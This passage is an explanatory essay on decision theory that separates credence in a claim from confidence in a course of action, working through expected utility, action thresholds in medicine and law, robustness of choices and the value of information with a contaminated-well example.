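# Acting on the best available option without certainty: why confidence in evidence and confidence in a course of action differ

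## Two questions: what is true, and what should be done

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, evidence and justified belief. Decision theory studies how to choose between acts, especially when the person choosing does not know how each act would turn out. Both fields bear on the difference between how sure someone is that a claim is true and how sure they are that a particular act is the right one. These often differ, though people tend to treat them as the same in everyday speech. For example, a driver who does not expect to crash can still be sure that fastening a seat belt is right.

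A person can also be certain of the facts and unsure what to do. Suppose an official knows for certain that one programme will teach two more people to read and another will let two more people reach the age of sixty. The official may still have no idea which to fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this pair of outcomes to discuss whether a rational person must be able to rank every option against every other.

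People rarely notice how much they do without certainty. Many would refuse any gamble that risked their life to win $10, however good the odds. Yet as that encyclopedia entry points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death.

### The terms of a decision

A *credence* is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, as a number from 0 to 1. *Evidence* is anything relevant to whether the claim is true, such as a test result or a witness's report. A *premise* is a claim about the world that a decision appears to depend on.

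The remaining terms describe the decision, and most of them go back to the statistician Leonard Savage. An *option* is an act the person deciding could choose, including doing nothing and waiting. A *state of the world* is one way things might be that the person can't control and that affects how the options turn out. An *outcome* is what happens to the person, or to anything they care about, when they take a given option in a given state.

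Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrated the scheme with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good but ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five eggs but means washing the saucer whether or not the sixth is good. A cook who thinks the egg is probably good can still sensibly use the saucer.

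*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, as judged by the person choosing. It differs from money because the same sum can matter differently to different people. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man might reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to. Utility also doesn't have to be selfish, since a person can prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners.

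*Expected utility* combines the two kinds of number. For each state, multiply the probability of the state by the utility of the outcome that the option would have in it, then add up the results:

EU(option) = sum over all states of [probability of the state × utility of the option's outcome in that state]

The expected utility rule is to choose the option for which this sum is highest, or any one of them if several tie.

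### A well that may be contaminated

A household draws its drinking water from a well. Its credence that the well is contaminated is 0.10, so it is 90% sure the water is safe. Boiling the water removes all the harm but carries a loss of 1 unit, in fuel and trouble, whether or not the well is contaminated. Drinking the water unboiled carries a loss of 50 units if it is contaminated and none if it is safe. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, so the household wants the option with the lowest expected loss.

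| | Well contaminated (probability 0.10) | Well safe (probability 0.90) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drink it unboiled | 50 | 0 | 5 |

The sum for boiling is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1 = 1, and the sum for not boiling is 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 0 = 5. The household should therefore boil the water even though it is 90% sure that the water is safe. This is consistent because the 90% is a belief about the well, while the decision also depends on how bad each outcome would be.

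A worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows how much the sizes of utilities matter. A walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella has 5, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order and thinks rain equally likely. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

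So no credence settles a choice alone. A premise is worth acting on when its probability is above the *action threshold*, past which acting on it has higher expected utility than not acting. In the case of the well, that threshold is somewhere below 0.10.

Some informal evidence suggests that people with similar credences act differently. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used to survey users of an internet forum on probabilistic reasoning. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) reports that frequent users, many of whom had already paid for cryonics (freezing the brain after death in the hope that a later civilisation can revive it), put the chance of revival at 12%. A control group with no interest in cryonics gave a slightly higher figure, 15%. Alexander thinks the control group dismissed cryonics because its chance of working was under 50%, while the forum's regulars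 weighed a 12% chance of a very long life against the price. He may be right, but the figures fit equally well with the regulars wanting revival more or minding the price less, in which case both groups chose sensibly.

### Three things "confident" can mean

Much of the confusion between the two questions comes from the word "confident", which people use for at least three different things.

Sometimes it reports a credence. "I'm confident the water is safe" then means that the water is probably safe.

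"Confidence" sometimes refers to the quality of the evidence. The household's figure of 0.10 might come from laboratory tests on several hundred wells in the same valley, or from a neighbour's guess, which is much weaker evidence for the same number. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018), a decision theorist at HEC Paris, describes a doctor who judges each of two patients two-thirds likely to have a certain disease. All the tests support that figure for one patient, but the other patient's results contradict each other and two-thirds is a best guess. Hill reserves the word "confidence" for how sure the doctor is of the figure, as opposed to how sure the doctor is of the disease. Strictly, this is an attitude to one's own beliefs and not a measure of the evidence, but in Hill's examples scanty or conflicting evidence lowers it.

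"Confident" can also express a judgment about an act. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel uses it this way when he writes of the confidence to act on a belief. In *Uncertainty Phobia and Epistemic Forbearance in a Pandemic* (2022), a traveller remembers that the bus leaves at 5.10. If being late would be a mild nuisance, memory is good enough. If missing the bus means missing a train and then a flight, the traveller should look up the timetable. Shackel says that high stakes call for stronger evidence before one is certain. The case can be described more plainly in terms of credences and utilities. The traveller's memory is as reliable as before and the credence in 5.10 stays the same, but the consequences of being wrong are worse.

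Someone in the household could therefore be confident that the well is safe, have no confidence in the guesswork behind that opinion, and be entirely confident that the water should be boiled. If they say "I'm fairly confident about the well", they could be referring to any of these judgments, and a guest who takes it as advice may drink the water unboiled.

### What "you can't be certain" counts against

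The household can have good reason to boil its water without being certain that the well is contaminated. The calculation assumed a 0.90 probability that the well was safe, and boiling still came out ahead. Pointing out that the contamination is uncertain would refute a claim that the well is certainly contaminated, but it is no further reason against boiling, because the calculation already accounts for that uncertainty.

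The remark also applies to every other option. Someone who drinks the water unboiled cannot be certain that it is safe. If uncertainty were a reason not to act, it would count against drinking the water unboiled as much as against boiling it. The household would then have to go thirsty, and the results of that are uncertain too. People tend to miss this because they assume that one option, usually the one that involves doing less, needs no justification.

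A doubt affects the choice only if it changes something in the table. It might lower the probability of contamination enough to reverse the ranking, show that fuel is more expensive than the household thought, or add another option, such as sending a sample to a laboratory. Saying "You can't be certain" does none of these by itself, though people sometimes say it as a clumsy way of starting to raise one of them.

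Alexander's main target was this mistake on a larger scale. In February 2020, he notes, even skilled forecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, which it did. He concludes that the pandemic was hard to foresee and that journalists should not be blamed for missing it, but he criticizes them for going from "this probably won't be a disaster" to "there is no need to prepare". A writer in UnHerd made the same point with Russian roulette, which people decline to play although the chance of surviving a turn is about 83%. Alexander says less about the burdens of taking precautions. He asserts that a 10 or 20% risk of catastrophe would have justified quarantine and social distancing, but he gives no calculation, though those measures are far more burdensome than boiling a pan of water. His general point still holds, because whether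 the measures were worthwhile depended on both their burdens and the probabilities, and "we don't know that it will be bad" did not settle that question.

Alexander tells a similar story about face masks. The CDC, the American public-health agency, had advised the public against them for a decade, he thinks because medicine treats "not proven in several good trials" as if it meant "does not work". He put the chance that masks helped at perhaps 80%, and weighed that against the small bother of wearing one. The 80% is a rough guess, and he is reconstructing the agency's thinking. But the inference he describes would be bad whoever made it, because it treats a lack of proof as enough reason to advise against wearing a mask.

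This reasoning favours neither bold action nor caution as a general policy. If boiling cost the household 10 units instead of 1, the advice would be reversed, even with the same uncertainty about the well.

### Why expected utility, and who disputes it

Savage thought that most philosophers who tried to extend logic to uncertain matters had started with the wrong question. They asked how far one proposition supports another, but he wrote that people ultimately want "criteria for deciding among possible courses of action". The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had taken a similar approach in 1926, sketching how a person's degrees of belief and strengths of desire could both be inferred from their preferences among gambles. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats the laws of probability as a condition of consistency for anyone who acts to maximise expected utility.

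Savage supplied the full proof in a book first published in 1954. He began with conditions on a person's preferences among acts, without assuming any numbers. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone whose preferences instead run in a circle, with C preferred to A, will pay a little to trade C for B, then trade B for A and A for C, ending up where they began with less money. Another condition, the *sure-thing principle*, is that a person comparing two acts should ignore any state in which both lead to the same outcome. These conditions look much weaker than the rule of maximizing expected utility, but Savage showed that anyone who meets them and a few others chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities for the states and a utility for each outcome, and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility.

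Savage compared this theory to logic and wanted to use it "to police my own decisions for consistency". He did not mean it mainly as a description of how people behave, since they often behave otherwise. It became the standard account of how people should make decisions. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) call it "the sole claimant to the throne of rationality" within economic theory, though they dispute that it deserves that status.

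The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility theory, lists four main problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, probabilities that no single number captures, and aversion to risk. The best-known case, from the French economist Maurice Allais, concerns risk. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33 in 100 chance of $2,500 to a 34 in 100 chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, so by the sure-thing principle they should not affect which option one prefers. No assignment of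 utilities to the sums of money yields both preferences, but plenty of people, on reflection, see nothing wrong with having them.

Some philosophers reply by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as worse than ordinary winning nothing. Others, including Lara Buchak, change the rule so that a person may reasonably give extra weight to the worse possibilities. This dispute doesn't affect the well example, because boiling has no bad outcome and a more cautious rule favors it even more. An objection to the figure of 0.10 could affect it. Some theorists deny that thin evidence justifies any single probability, and a range that extended low enough would leave the two options unranked.

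## How likely must a premise be before it is worth acting on?

A household that thinks its well is 10% likely to be contaminated should boil the water, but at some lower probability boiling stops being worth the fuel. That probability is the action threshold, and it depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way to calculate it for medicine in 1975. They considered a doctor who has no further tests to order and must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease.

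### From four outcomes to one number

The doctor can treat or not treat, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Each of the four combinations has a utility.

| | Patient has the disease (probability p) | Patient does not (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The expected utilities of the two options are:

EU(treat) = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

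EU(do not treat) = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives:

EU(treat) − EU(do not treat) = p × (U1 − U3) − (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

Pauker and Kassirer gave names to the two differences. The *net benefit*, B, is U1 − U3, or how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. The *net harm*, H, is U4 − U2, or how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had it. Treating is then the better option when

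p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B), or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + B/H).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. It is 0.5 when B and H are equal, so "more likely than not" is the right test only when the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

For the well, H is 1, the fuel and trouble of boiling water that was safe anyway. B is 49, because a household that boils contaminated water avoids a loss of 50 but still loses 1 by boiling it. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 49), or 0.02, and the household's credence of 0.10 is five times that. If the fuel and trouble came to 10, H would be 10, B would be 40, and the threshold would rise to 0.20, above the household's credence.

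If a medical treatment's net benefit to people with a disease is nine times its net harm to people without it, the threshold for treating is a 10% chance of disease. Suppose 100 patients each have that chance. Treating all of them helps about 10 people by nine units each and harms about 90 by one unit each, so the gains and losses cancel out. If the chance were 15%, treating everyone would bring 135 units of benefit and 85 of harm, even though 85 patients didn't need the treatment.

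The formula assumes B and H are both positive. If the treatment does healthy people no harm, the threshold is zero and any chance of disease is enough. If it leaves even sick people worse off, no probability justifies it. The formula also assumes the doctor has to choose now. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing first, which is best when the probability lies between a lower and an upper threshold.

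### Reasonable doubt as a threshold

The legal scholar John Kaplan had already applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. A juror can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Under Kaplan's rule, as given in MIT OpenCourseWare's 2012 lecture notes on his "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", the juror should convict when the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. This is the medical formula with Dg in place of B and Di in place of H. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

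Kaplan's rule also explains why civil courts require less proof than criminal courts. When one person sues another over money, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so the threshold is about 0.5, which is the "preponderance of the evidence" standard. American courts require more proof in some civil cases, such as those about fraud or the loss of citizenship, and Kaplan attributed this to the higher stakes.

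"Ten times as bad" has to mean that the difference in utility between acquitting and convicting an innocent person is ten times the difference between convicting and acquitting a guilty one. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, compares utility to temperature in Celsius, which has no natural zero. A ratio of two utilities is meaningless for the same reason that 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, but a ratio of two differences in utility is meaningful.

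*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) gives an example of how the threshold depends on these gaps. A juror assigns a utility of 1 to convicting a guilty person, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent one, 1/2 to acquitting a guilty one and 0 to convicting an innocent one. H, the gap between the two outcomes for an innocent person, is then 2/3, and B, the gap for a guilty person, is 1/2. This makes the threshold 4/7, or about 0.57. The juror should therefore convict even when guilt is only a little more likely than not, although they consider convicting an innocent person the worst outcome.

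Lawyers have proposed ratios for comparing wrongful acquittals with wrongful convictions for centuries. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) lists William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, along with John Fortescue's ratio of twenty to one and Matthew Hale's of five to one. If these ratios describe how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, the probability of guilt needed to convict is about 0.91, 0.95 and 0.83, respectively. American judges have quoted Blackstone enthusiastically, but they refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and many won't let anyone define it for the jury.

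Blackstone's remark can also be read as a target for the number of mistakes of each kind, but DeKay shows that a threshold of 0.91 won't reliably produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Suppose that juries using this threshold judge probabilities accurately and that each of 1,000 defendants is 95% likely to be guilty. The juries convict them all, 50 of them wrongly. If each defendant is instead 80% likely to be guilty, the juries acquit them all, 800 of them wrongly. Both sets of verdicts follow correctly from the same view of how bad each mistake is, but the number of mistakes also depends on who comes to trial and how good the evidence is.

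Judges disagree about the threshold for conviction. Judicature's *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a 1971 survey by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan in which about a third of the judges who replied put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 100% certainty, a third at 90 or 95%, and a third at 80%. An 80% threshold implies that convicting an innocent person is four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and a 95% threshold implies nineteen times. A 100% threshold implies that one wrongful conviction is worse than letting any number of guilty people go free, and a court that applied it strictly could hardly convict anyone. Early English juries may have come close to this. The most common scholarly account, according to Pi and colleagues, is that jurors believed a wrongful conviction would damn their souls, so they acquitted on any doubt and rarely convicted. Historians still dispute how much religion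 influenced them.

One of Tribe's objections to Kaplan's approach was that the harm of a wrongful conviction depends on how sure the jury was. It seems worse to convict an innocent person whose guilt looked 58% likely than one whose guilt looked almost certain. The utilities would then change with the probability of guilt, so Tribe argued that there might be no single threshold for conviction. DeKay worked through the algebra and found that there is still exactly one threshold if the harm of each mistake changes linearly with that probability.

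Another objection concerns who should choose the utilities. Kaplan thought they would vary with the crime and even the defendant. But a juror might then convict a man with a long criminal record on weak evidence, thinking that little is lost if he didn't commit this crime. Tribe answered that lawmakers should set the standard for the whole system in advance. This keeps a threshold but takes the choice of values away from the jury, which seems right, since defendants have a claim to equal treatment.

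Tribe worried mainly about what a trial expresses. A jury that openly accepts a one in twenty chance that the defendant is innocent tells that person it would rather run the risk than ask for better proof. He thought the law leaves "reasonable doubt" vague because it can't require certainty and shouldn't say so openly. That may be a good reason not to give jurors a number, but it doesn't show that the law can do without a threshold, because any system that convicts on less than certainty accepts some risk to innocent people. Vagueness also causes problems. Pi and colleagues cite studies in which lawyers and lay people understood the phrase very differently, so one jury may convict on evidence that would lead another to acquit. In England, LSE's *A vague concept* (2026) reports a survey that found a serious risk that jurors told to be "sure" of guilt will think they must be "absolutely certain".

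### Bradford Hill's case for action

Public-health officials face the same problem when they suspect that something is making people ill. *The Environment and Disease* (1965), an address by the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill, lists nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another, and ends by discussing when to act. Hill thought that scientists should judge the evidence on its merits, whatever depends on the answer. But people in occupational medicine usually want to do something about a hazard, and for that purpose he accepted "differential standards before we convict".

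He gave examples at three levels:

- Relatively slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because he thought that no great harm would follow if the drug turned out to be safe.
- Fair evidence might be enough to replace an industrial oil that probably causes cancer with one that doesn't.
- Very strong evidence should come before making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

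He described the strength of evidence without giving probabilities, but his examples fit the formula well. The harm of acting on a false alarm rises from the first example to the last, and so does the threshold. Even the highest threshold fell short of certainty. He warned that requiring very strong evidence didn't mean answering every critic before acting, and that the incompleteness of all scientific work gives nobody "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

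Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, think that this page matters more than the nine considerations, though they admit that finding modern decision theory there would be reading too much into it. They also criticise the morning-sickness example. Bradford Hill joked that the "good lady" would survive without her drug, which ignores what she wants and assumes without evidence that going without does little harm. If the sickness is severe and the drug works, H is much larger than he supposed, and slight evidence isn't enough to justify restricting it. They also cite Bendectin, a popular morning-sickness drug that left the market and later regained its reputation.

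They think a 50-50 chance that a chemical is dangerous could justify banning it if it is easy to replace. But they complain that regulators banned phenylpropanolamine, a popular decongestant, on weak evidence and without considering what consumers would lose. They also criticise versions of the precautionary principle that call for restricting a product until someone proves it safe. Under that rule, as under one that requires proof of harm before any restriction, regulators don't weigh the probability of harm against what is at stake.

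### Whether doctors reason this way

The formula describes what doctors should do if they accept expected utility. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tried to find out what doctors actually do. They surveyed 41 people online, 39 of them practising physicians. Each participant read six short cases, three about a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and three about acute myeloid leukaemia that might relapse. For each disease, the researchers varied the size of the treatment's benefits relative to its harms.

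| Benefit compared with harm | Would treat the embolism | Would treat the leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Low (high threshold) | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Medium | 40 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| High (low threshold) | 41 of 41 | 36 of 41 |

The embolism cases are more useful because they all gave the same probability of disease, 50%. When the balance of benefit and harm got worse, the number of participants who would treat fell from 40 to 16. They had no new reason to doubt the diagnosis, so the change must have come from what they thought was at stake. The leukaemia cases described the risk of relapse in words, which makes it harder to separate the effect of probability from the effect of the stakes.

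The researchers then compared three ways of calculating the threshold. The expected-utility version used values of B and H from the medical literature. For the regret version, each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a treatment the patient needed and how much they would regret giving one the patient didn't need. The dual-process version combined the two, on the theory that people decide partly by fast intuition and partly by slow analysis.

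The expected-utility version recommended treatment in all six cases and matched 168 of the 246 decisions, or 68%. The regret version matched 76% and the dual-process version 85%. The odds of a match were 2.61 times as high for the dual-process version as for expected utility (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) and 1.75 times as high as for regret (1.11 to 2.77). The article swaps 2.61 and 1.75, as the confidence intervals show. The regret version's advantage over expected utility was smaller and could be due to chance.

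The results of Djulbegovic and colleagues don't quite show, as they conclude, that doctors don't follow expected utility even after someone tells them what it recommends. The doctors may have accepted the rule but disagreed with the numbers, since the expected-utility version gave everyone the same values from journals, while the regret version used each doctor's own. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that regret leads to the same threshold formula as expected utility. In its example, a doctor who rates the regret of failing to treat at 60 and the regret of treating needlessly at 30 has a threshold of 1/(1 + 60/30), or 33%. The dual-process version had a similar advantage to the regret version, since it also used the doctors' personal ratings.

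The survey was also too small, at 41 people, to compare the three versions reliably within each case, as the researchers acknowledge. They recruited through one university and an email group on evidence-based medicine, and 71% of the participants already knew the principles of decision analysis. Twenty-five had never treated the leukaemia. Before the first case of each disease, the researchers told participants the probability above which they should treat, and everyone saw all three versions. This may have prompted them to think in terms of thresholds. The results are decent evidence that doctors respond to benefits and harms as well as to probability, but weak evidence about which theory describes them best.

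### When the outcome defines the disease

The threshold formula can give a badly wrong answer if p and B both include the same uncertainty. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with patients who have had a blood clot in a vein or lung and may have another. Anticoagulant drugs make a second clot less likely but can cause bleeding. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. The researchers put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

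Suppose first that a clot and a bleed are equally bad. For a patient who has the disease, the drug prevents a clot with a probability of 0.812 × 0.071, or about 5.8%. This equals H + B, because B is the benefit that remains after subtracting the risk of bleeding. Dividing 4.8% by 5.8% gives 83%, which is how likely the disease must be to justify giving the drug. A doctor who withheld the drug because the chance of another clot is only 7.1% would be comparing the threshold with the wrong probability.

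But the 7.1% is already part of the 83%, since it was used to calculate the benefit. These patients certainly have a tendency to form clots, but it is uncertain whether a clot will follow. Comparing the two figures counts that uncertainty twice, as if a patient had a 7.1% chance of having the tendency and then a 7.1% chance of a clot from it.

The 2018 paper therefore sets p to 1 and calculates a threshold for the risk of the outcome instead. The drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot without it is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The trial patients' risk was 7.1%, so on these figures they should take it.

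The household could make the same mistake with its well. Suppose contaminated water makes someone ill only one time in five, and an illness causes a loss of 250 units. The average loss from drinking contaminated water is still 50, so the threshold for contamination is still 0.02. The chance that someone will fall ill is 0.10 × 0.2, which is also 0.02. If the household compared this chance with the threshold for contamination, it would wrongly conclude that boiling and not boiling were equally good. The right threshold for illness is 1/250, or 0.004, and the chance of illness is five times that. A threshold applies only to one exact premise, so changing the premise from "the water is contaminated" to "someone will fall ill" changes the threshold.

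### Where the values come from

B and H are often uncertain too, so the formula can seem more precise than it is, but expected utility can handle this uncertainty like any other. If the household thinks the loss from contaminated water is equally likely to be 20 or 80 units, it can use the average, 50, and the threshold stays at 0.02. It should average the losses rather than the thresholds they would give separately, 0.05 and 0.0125, which average about 0.03.

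The treatment may also fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's formula to include this possibility, and also rearranges it to find how likely a treatment must be to work before it is worth giving. If boiling removed the harm only half the time, the household's threshold would double to 0.04. At a credence of 0.10, boiling is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 20% chance of working. These calculations depend on averages and chances of success, and if those are guesses, the threshold is too.

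The objection that B and H are value judgements is correct. Measuring bleeding rates can't establish how bad a patient would find a bleed compared with a clot. In the research that the 2018 paper cites, most patients thought a bleed was about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for taking the drug from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. Two patients with the same evidence and the same 3% risk of another clot could therefore be right to make opposite choices.

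This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the evidence alone will settle what to do. It is less of a problem for the formula, because a doctor who treats everyone above a fixed risk also makes a value judgement without stating it. The 2018 paper criticises guideline panels for often recommending thresholds without showing how they calculated them. But it is doubtful that patients' values bring the formula into line with those guidelines, as the paper claims. The guidelines class a five-year risk of 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, whereas the trial lasted 6 to 12 months. Of those three figures, only 3% falls within the calculated range of 0.3% to 5.9%.

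Learning what someone values is also difficult. Tsalatsanis and colleagues use ratings of regret because the standard methods are slow and confusing, and because most treatments have several good and bad effects that are hard to weigh one by one. But a doctor who rates their regret over two mistakes at 60 and 30 may not mean that one is exactly twice as bad as the other, and a different ratio would give a different threshold.

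People can also use the formula in reverse to find out what they disagree about. Someone who accepts that the well is 10% likely to be contaminated and still thinks that boiling isn't worth it must believe that H is at least a ninth of B. The rest of the household can ask whether this person really believes that. The person may say that fuel is scarce or that a stomach upset isn't so terrible, and the household can discuss either claim. Replying that the water is probably fine adds nothing, because they have already agreed on how probable that is. People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the values. Someone who puts the burden of boiling at 4 units instead of 1 has a threshold of 0.08, which is still below 0.10, so they should boil the water too.

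## When is a choice settled, and when is it worth waiting for more evidence?

The household with the suspect well can be sure it should boil its water, even though boiling will probably turn out to be a waste of fuel. Being confident in an option is therefore different from expecting it to turn out best.

### What makes a choice secure

Boiling the water will turn out better only if the well is contaminated, and the chance of that is 10%. If the household had to bet on which option would turn out better, it should bet on drinking the water unboiled.

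The *margin* of a choice is the gap in expected utility between the best option and the next best. In the well example, boiling the water has an expected loss of 1 unit, for the trouble it takes, and not boiling it has an expected loss of 5, so the margin is 4 units.

*Robustness* is how far the probabilities or values could change before another option became best. Drinking the water unboiled would become the best option if the credence in contamination fell from 0.10 to below 0.02, if the loss from drinking contaminated water fell from 50 to below 10, or if the trouble of boiling rose from 1 to above 5.

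These measures can point in opposite directions, as a comparison of three households shows. They face the same losses but have different credences.

| Credence in contamination | Best option | Chance it turns out best | Margin | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Drink unboiled | 99% | 0.5 | Credence above 0.02 |
| 0.02 | Tie | – | 0 | Any change |
| 0.10 | Boil | 10% | 4 | Credence below 0.02 |

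The household at 0.01 is almost certain that its choice will turn out best, but it would gain only half a unit on average by choosing correctly, and it would have to switch if its credence doubled. The household at 0.10 has better reason to be confident in its choice. The chance of turning out best is a poor guide because it doesn't depend on how much better or worse each option would be, so a wasted pan of fuel counts as much as a poisoning.

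The household whose probability of contamination is 0.02 might have excellent evidence. Suppose that engineers tested all 10,000 wells in a valley, found exactly 200 contaminated, and then lost the list of which ones. Each household would know that the probability for its own well is exactly 0.02, and nobody could improve on that figure without testing the well again. But boiling and not boiling both have an expected loss of 1, so the household has no reason to prefer either.

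Medical researchers often test how robust a choice is by finding its "tipping point", the value at which another option becomes better. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of whether to give steroids to pregnant women with a respiratory infection who were at risk of giving birth early. The best estimate was that 22% of women on steroids would need intensive care, and steroids remained the better option unless that figure reached 32%. A doctor can then ask whether 32% is plausible for, say, an older patient, without settling whether 22% is exactly right.

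Changing one number at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. Suppose the household's credence in contamination were half as high, the loss from contamination half as large, or the trouble of boiling twice as great. With any one of these changes, it should still boil its water. With all three, boiling has an expected loss of 2 and not boiling has an expected loss of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, so it should drink the water unboiled.

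### Dominance

Sometimes no change in credence could reverse the choice. Suppose everyone in a household wants tea, and their well may be contaminated. Boiling the water is better if the well is contaminated, and also better if it is clean, because they want hot water anyway. One option *dominates* another when it is better in every state of the world. The choice then doesn't depend on whether the well is contaminated, so two people who disagree about that can still agree to boil the water.

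This reasoning works only if the choice doesn't affect which state comes about. Suppose the well's cover is cracked. Repairing it makes contamination less likely, so the household can't reject the repair on the grounds that it would be wasted if the well became contaminated and unnecessary if the well stayed clean.

### What a test is worth

The household could also find out more before it chooses. The *value of information* is the amount by which learning something before choosing reduces the expected loss. The household's best current option, boiling, has an expected loss of 1.

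Suppose a test would reveal for certain whether the well is contaminated. There is a 10% chance that the household would find contamination and boil the water, for a loss of 1, and a 90% chance that it would find the water clean and drink it, for no loss. The expected loss is then 0.1, so perfect information is worth 1 − 0.1, or 0.9 units, which is the most that any test of the well can be worth.

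Real tests make mistakes, so suppose one detects 95% of contamination but also wrongly flags 10% of clean wells. The chance of a positive result is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.185. After a positive result, the chance of contamination is 0.095/0.185, or about 51%, and the household should boil. After a negative result (probability 0.815), the chance of contamination is 0.005/0.815, or about 0.6%. This is below the 2% threshold, so the household should drink the water unboiled, with an expected loss of about 0.307. The expected loss with the test is 0.185 × 1 + 0.815 × 0.307, or 0.435, so the test is worth 0.565 units.

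The household gains from testing by saving fuel, at some added risk. If it boiled the water without testing, nobody would fall ill. If it relies on the test, there is an 81% chance that the test will correctly clear the well and save the fuel, and a 1 in 200 chance that it will miss contamination and the household will drink bad water. The fuel saving is worth 0.81 units on average, and the added risk reduces that by 0.245, leaving a net gain of 0.565 units.

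A less sensitive test could be worth nothing. If it detected only 70% of contamination, a positive result would raise the household's credence to 0.44 and a negative one would lower it to 0.036. Both are above 0.02, so the household would boil the water whatever the result. With the same rate of false alarms, a test would have to detect more than about 83% of contamination to be worth anything to this household.

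The value of information also depends on how close the choice is. At a credence of exactly 0.02, the household has no reason to prefer either option, and perfect information would be worth 0.98 units, the most it could be worth at any credence. So when a choice is close, it may make more sense to look for a test than to worry about which option to take.

### Why free evidence is worth having

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why people should act on probabilities that take more evidence into account. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains the puzzle with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Ayer was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view, the probability that Eclipse will win, given only that the champion jockey is riding, is just as correct as the probability given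 everything known about the race. Yet anyone would rather bet using the fuller evidence.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Ramsey had sketched a similar result in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage proved a version in his 1954 book.

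The well test shows why the theorem is true. Each figure below is the part of an option's expected loss that comes from cases with a given test result.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1 |
| Drink unboiled | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
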